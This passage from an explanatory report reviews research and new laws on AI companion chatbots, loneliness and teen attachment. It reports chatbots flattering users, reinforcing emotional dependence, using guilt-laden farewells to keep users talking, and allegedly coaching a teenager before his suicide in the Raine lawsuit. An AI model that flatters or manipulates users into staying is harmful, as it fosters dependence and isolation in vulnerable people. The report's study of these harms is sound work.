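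Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot establish causation, but it does count against the idea that companion chatbots make up for a small social network. The survey found no sign that having few confidants matters less for people who use chatbots for companionship.

### Following users for a year

Surveying the same people twice can show whether chatbot use or lower wellbeing came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. According to its subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

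After adjusting for people's initial wellbeing and later chatbot use, the researchers found that how intensively people used chatbots at the start, whether for companionship or not, did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Neither did companionship use or self-disclosure. The researchers did find an indirect link. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who were intensive users at that point had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people.

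The second half of that path compares answers from the same survey so, as in the original study, it is unclear which factor came first. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot afterwards. The indirect effects were also tiny, at about −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They found that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship later, and that people who turned to chatbots were more likely to be lonely later. The second finding makes it less likely that the link exists only because lonely people seek out chatbots. But another factor, such as a divorce that unfolds over several months,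 could still increase chatbot use first and loneliness later.

Some of these studies share researchers, so they are not fully independent. The same Stanford laboratory ran the Character.AI surveys and the trial that paid people to stop using AI. Folk and Dunn also worked on the student trial.

### Who the users are

Survey findings differ on whether people who turn to AI for emotional reasons are isolated. A German survey of nearly 3,300 adults found that people who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were lonelier and more socially withdrawn, particularly men and young people (Bükow, 2025, *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*). But Crédoc, a French research centre, found that people who used AI for emotional reasons had more active social lives than average and still felt lonely. In its survey, 23% of people under 40 used AI for psychological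 support, friendship or romance.

Both could be right, since a person can see plenty of people without feeling close to any of them. Almost 60% of the Character.AI users in Zhang's first survey were in a romantic relationship, and single people were slightly less likely than others to give companionship as their main reason for using the app. A campaign aimed only at people who live alone would miss many people who seek company from AI.

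Older people may respond differently. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. She doesn't mention a comparison group, and people in De Freitas's week-long experiment who only answered surveys also became less lonely, so the chatbot may not have caused the improvement. Still, a chatbot could displace less human company for an older person with few visitors than for a first-year student.

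None of the randomised trials specifically recruited severely isolated people. In De Freitas's experiments, the average participant began at about 36 out of 100 for loneliness. The trials therefore provide the least evidence about the people who stand to benefit most and who may also be most at risk of harm.

### Fitting the results together

| Study | What people used | Compared with | When measured | Loneliness with AI |
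|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Friendly custom chatbot | A stranger | After 15 minutes | Similar fall |
| De Freitas and colleagues | The same, with memory | Surveys only | After each daily chat | Lower |
| Li, Folk and colleagues | Supportive custom chatbot | A one-sentence journal | After two weeks | Similar |
| Li, Folk and colleagues | Supportive custom chatbot | A fellow student | After two weeks | Higher |
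| Fréget and colleagues | Any AI tool, for personal topics | Usual behaviour | After four weeks | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | AI assistants, mostly for tasks | Giving them up | Over two weeks | Higher |

Timing explains much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt just after a conversation, when relief should be greatest, while the trials with less favourable results asked about a longer period or followed up after several weeks. A chatbot can make someone feel a little better each evening without making them less lonely by the end of the month, and it could make them lonelier if those evenings replaced time with other people.

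A chatbot's effect on loneliness also depends on what it is compared with. In a 15-minute chat, a stranger cannot do much more than a chatbot can, but over two weeks a stranger can become a friend. Someone who would otherwise spend the evening with friends therefore has more to lose from using a chatbot than someone who would spend it alone.

The student and French trials seem to conflict, since the chatbot left students no lonelier than a journal did but made French adults lonelier than their usual routine did. This may be because the student trial was smaller. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an effect that a trial of 12,000 people could detect. The French participants also had to talk about personal matters, which may encourage rumination more than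 ordinary chat about university life.

The products also differed. De Freitas's team and the student researchers built their own chatbots, while the French participants chose tools such as ChatGPT. Apart from Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the evidence on companion products mostly comes from surveys of people who had already chosen them. None of these trials randomly assigned some long-term companion users to stop, so the effect on the most attached users is still unknown.

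### Which results are about design

Most of these studies show what happens when people use a chatbot, but not which feature is responsible. A less sycophantic model might help if the French participants became lonelier because the AI agreed with all their complaints, but it might make little difference if they became lonelier because they stayed at home to write to it.

De Freitas's comparison of three chatbots provides evidence about design, because the chatbots shared an underlying model but differed in instructions and presentation. A caring manner increased short-term relief. The MIT and OpenAI trial varied voice and topic but found no reliable effect of either. Kirk's group varied relationship-seeking behaviour and found no lasting effect on loneliness or health. The surveys link self-disclosure to lower wellbeing among people who use chatbots for companionship, but a user's decision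 to disclose is not a design feature, even if an app encourages it.

Constant availability is harder to assess. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people ask an AI partly because it is always there and they do not have to bother anyone, which would make availability a cause of lost contact with other people. But their participants gave up AI assistants entirely, so they lost the assistants' speed and knowledge as well as their availability. To isolate availability, researchers could give two groups the same companion and make it unavailable to one group in the evenings, when people might otherwise have dinner with someone.

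## Changing the design: company rules, laws and tested alternatives

Lawmakers and companies are already changing how companion chatbots behave, mostly without experiments that show which changes help. The strictest new rules protect children, and they target many of the features that teenagers themselves describe.

### What teenagers' reliance seems to depend on

For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, three researchers at Drexel University collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They used keywords to find posts about attachment, distress and overuse. A language model then used clues such as mentions of teachers or parents to pick out posts that 13- to 17-year-olds had probably written. The final set contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

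The posts described comfort, recognition and practice for difficult conversations, but also dependence and trouble at school. Some users felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence, even though they knew it was artificial. Nobody verified the writers' ages, and the keywords were more likely to pick up posts about problems, so the study cannot show how common these experiences are among teenagers.

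The researchers explain the attachment through three components, which together make the relationship feel mutual.

| Component | What it gives the relationship | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fit what the user has just written | A responsive present | Let conversations end naturally |
| Memory that carries over between conversations | A shared past | Let users inspect, correct, delete and export memories |
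| A stable character with apparent preferences and feelings | A social other | Keep the personality coherent without claiming feelings or needs |

They also propose a "companion harness", software around the language model that would control which memories the model receives and check each reply for problems such as simulated jealousy before the user sees it. The harness is only a concept so far. The three components are an interpretation of the posts, and the posts cannot show how much removing any one component would reduce reliance.

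### Which rules are in force

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 US states that had laws on companion chatbots in September 2026. Three of those laws were in effect at the time. The table covers the laws of New York, California, China and the European Union.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
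| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Everyone | In force since February 2025 |
| New York's first companion law | All users | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | All users, with extra rules for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| New York's second companion law | Minors, and anyone whose age the company has not checked | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
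| California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law | Minors | Starts on 1 January 2027, with most design rules from 1 July |

For the first six months of next year, California law might not require companies to remind minors to take a break from chatbots and that the chatbot is not human. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires these reminders at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. The text of Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes that requirement and does not delay the deletion, but its own rules on reminders do not start until July.

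The laws also cover more than dedicated companion apps. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably includes some general assistants. New York's second law goes further and covers nearly any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State had objected to the breadth of an earlier draft. The final version changed the term from "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion" but kept almost the same definition.

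### Approval without flattery

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to support people without flattering them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, makes avoiding sycophancy a default. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial. The company also describes the Model Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it.

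In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, its main statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is, so that people return because they benefit, not because they feel compelled to. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere.

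Some tests check whether models meet such standards. OpenAI tests for "emotional reliance", which it defines as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Search Engine Journal reports that after an update in October 2025, ChatGPT's default model gave 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard. These are OpenAI's own evaluations of replies, and they do not show whether users became less dependent.

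In 2025, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face published INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 messages based partly on Reddit posts about emotional bonds with chatbots. It classifies replies by whether they reinforce companionship, for example by flattering users or encouraging them to keep talking, or maintain boundaries, for example by suggesting that users talk to a friend. All four models tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though newer models have since replaced them. The benchmark makes models easy to compare, but a warm reply that scores badly might still help a lonely user.

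The new laws also restrict how chatbots express approval of users. New York's second law bars "flattery or sycophancy" with minors, and Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against praise that is excessive for the context. China's rules protect adults too. Providers may not pander excessively to users or make emotional dependence a goal of the service, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

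In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from banned behaviour. California's wording clearly allows a chatbot to tell a 15-year-old who has just finished an essay, "Well done, that was hard". New York's probably does too, but a cautious company might remove such replies anyway.

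No published trial has compared frank and flattering companions over months of use. The short experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that frankness would make users more willing to mend relationships but less likely to want to return to the chatbot. A company that made its chatbot franker on its own could lose users to competitors, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all companies.

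### Memory that users or parents control

Apps can limit memory by letting users edit it, deleting it after a set time or keeping it off by default. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to turn off memory of earlier conversations for children by default, and only a parent will be able to turn it on. Users aged 16 and 17 will still be able to continue an old conversation, as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them.

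New York's second law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), is stricter. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 16-year-old mentioned her sister's exam on Tuesday, the chatbot could not ask her about it on Saturday.

The same rule could prevent a chatbot from using a more important memory. If a teenager mentioned thoughts of self-harm last night, the New York text appears to bar the chatbot from taking that into account this evening. The text has no exception for safety, whereas Adam's Law excludes information needed to keep the child safe from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can issue regulations that might settle how companies should handle such cases.

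Limiting a chatbot's memory may protect privacy more than it reduces attachment, since memory made little difference to how people felt about the chatbot in the trials by Akbulut's and Kirk's groups. But those trials studied adults for a month or less, and a teenager who has confided in the same character for a year might be upset if the chatbot's record of those conversations suddenly disappeared.

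### Fewer claims of feelings, and reminders

Companies can make a chatbot seem less like a person by preventing it from claiming to have feelings or a life of its own, or they can keep the character unchanged and remind users that it is an AI.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, favoured a version of the first approach in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025). She wanted ChatGPT to be warm without implying an inner life, and argued that giving it a fictional backstory or romantic interests would invite unhealthy dependence. Paradot does the opposite, giving its characters jobs and home cities.

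For minors, both new state laws restrict chatbots' claims to have emotions. New York also bars chatbots from presenting outputs as their personal opinions, which could include naming a favourite film. China has banned AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

The month-long trial by Kirk's group comes closest to testing this approach. Together with the short experiments on loneliness by De Freitas and colleagues, it suggests that a less warm design may give people less comfort in the moment without affecting their health over a month. The trial cannot isolate the effect of removing claims of feelings, because its chatbots also differed in other social cues.

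Reminders are easier to require. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the text of New York's first law, which requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), the New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that a reminder interrupts the process of attachment.

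Many heavy users will rarely see the later notices. A provider needs to show only one notice a day to someone who chats for two hours in the morning and two in the evening. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that China requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a pop-up message when a user shows signs of dependence. The pop-up rule reaches people whom a timer would miss, but providers have to monitor users' emotional state to comply.

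Users may also ignore reminders, since most already know they are talking to an AI. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use technology for their health, have warned that reminders could harm isolated users by making them feel more alone. That is plausible for someone in distress who has no one else to talk to, but nobody appears to have tested repeated reminders on long-term users. A trial could compare the standard notice with one that also suggests contacting a particular friend, and measure both distress and time spent in the app.

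### Notifications and time limits

The simplest alternative to a companion that writes first is one that waits for the user. Under Adam's Law, push notifications for children will be off by default, and only a parent will be able to turn them on. New York's second law bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions but does not ban notifications. A message asking "Are you still feeling sad?" would break it, while one announcing a new voice feature might not.

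Research on phone notifications suggests that delivering them in batches may be better than turning them off completely. In a 2019 experiment, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues found that people felt better when their notifications arrived in three batches a day, but people who received none felt more anxious about missing something. Most of those notifications were unrelated to chatbots, so companion apps would need their own test.

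Companies and lawmakers are also trying to limit how long people use chatbots. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes built-in break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. In late October 2025, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then reduced the limit until it ended such chats for them in November. Adam's Law will set default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours a day. The daily limit applies separately to each company, so a child who reaches it on one app could switch to another company's app.

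China's experience with video games shows that such limits may not reduce use much. In 2019, the country restricted minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards. Their data did not identify which players were minors, so they could have missed a change in that group.

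Companion chatbot companies could easily test limits on their own products, and regulators are beginning to ask what the companies know. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement, develop characters and measure harm to children. The inquiry does not set design rules, but it could be valuable because the companies have usage data that outside researchers lack.

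### Letting people leave

When a user says goodbye, a better-designed chatbot would say goodbye too. Flourish, the wellbeing app in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, already did so. This is one of the few alternatives researchers have tested directly. In an experiment by the same team, people left much sooner after a neutral farewell than after a manipulative one.

Adam's Law will require companies to take reasonable measures against chatbots that discourage children from taking breaks, suggest that children need to return often, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. China's rules bar emotional manipulation that leads users of any age to make unreasonable decisions, as 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*.

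The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A single "You're leaving already?" would almost certainly not qualify, because it delays the user by a minute at most. An app that used guilt every night to keep a vulnerable person awake would be a much stronger case, though a regulator would need evidence about what happened to that person. The Act also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This would cover some companion users, but the ban does not mention loneliness.

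*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that users who leave for good be able to delete their memories or take their history elsewhere without pressure to stay, and that they receive both technical and emotional support when they leave. Character.AI's sale shows why control over old conversations matters, since users who want to leave may also want to decide who keeps their chats.

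Stanford's 2026 report proposes a broader change, which is to design companions as practice for human relationships rather than replacements for them. According to Linthicum, it also calls on companies to resist maximising engagement and to work with academics, who can study users over time more independently. Such a companion might help a shy student rehearse an invitation, then ask the next day whether she had sent it. That follow-up would need memory and perhaps an unprompted message, both of which the new laws restrict for minors. No one has yet tested whether this design leads people to see more of their friends.

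### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have challenged chatbot design in court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem like real people, including a romantic partner and a therapist, and had released a product it knew was dangerous for children. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

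Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits in January 2026, including a Florida case that matches Garcia's, according to AlgeriaTech. The settlement means no jury will decide whether the design contributed to her son's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT's memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement made him dependent on it and drew him away from his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the design contributed to his death. The lawmakers behind Adam's Law present ChatGPT's role in his death as fact in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, which says he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

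Adam's Law could make similar cases easier to bring. From July 2027, a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, will be able to sue over specific failures, such as leaving notifications on by default or not taking reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to have emotions. Families will still have to show that the failure caused the harm and, if the harm is emotional, that the distress is serious.

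Levy reports that eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

### What restrictions could cost users

Restrictions could take support away from people who have little of it. The teenagers' posts include many accounts of comfort, and brief conversations with a caring chatbot relieve loneliness. Supporters of the new rules can reply that most of them change how a chatbot behaves and do not ban it, but this reply is weaker if companies find it cheaper to withdraw than to comply. The Chinese chatbots Doubao and Qwen removed user-created characters and other agents shortly before the country's rules took effect, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

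California's law also gives companies a reason to exclude minors. A company that excludes them only has to check users' ages and publish how it does so, while one that admits them must follow all the design rules. Some teenagers will be safer without a companion chatbot. Others may move to apps that ignore the law, and a lonely 17-year-old may lose a chatbot they talk to at night and have no one to talk to instead.

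Independent audits are the strongest check in Adam's Law, but most specialist companion companies will not face them for several years. Until 2032, the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits, and Character.AI and Chai AI both earn far less than that. The exemption spares small companies an expensive process, but it also covers the businesses that depend most on companionship.

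Adults can reasonably object to restrictions on the grounds that they know what they are choosing. Participants in Stanford's workshop disagreed about how far to restrict erotic role-play for adults, how much intimacy a companion should foster and when protection becomes paternalism. Letting adults choose is easiest to defend when the chatbot is honest and they can leave freely. That defence is weaker for tactics people would not choose if asked, such as making them feel guilty when they say goodnight. A sensible rule for adults could therefore allow a romantic character but not one that pressures the user to stay.

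Separate protections for children require companies to find out which users are children, which affects adults too. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that adults may have to pass age checks to keep features that the law bars for minors. Suppose that 100 of an app's 1,000 users are minors, roughly the share of Character.AI's US accounts that were registered to minors, and that an age check is wrong 5% of the time for both groups. It would flag 95 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people flagged would be adults who then had to prove their age.

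How much privacy people lose depends on the age-check method. Eichen and Leong explain that in California, a phone's operating system will send apps only an age range, such as 16 to 17 or 18 and over. This reveals little, though a child who set up the phone with a false age may pass as an adult. For websites, the proposed California rules would allow facial analysis or government identification, but also cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

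New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately in most cases and to offer at least one method that does not need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. Stanford's report favours device-level checks but notes that no trusted third-party system yet exists to do this at scale. These safeguards matter more for companion apps than for most services, because a leaked identity document could connect a person's name to years of private conversations. The AI Accountability Lab found gaps in several apps' privacy policies, which gives users little reason to trust those companies with identity documents.
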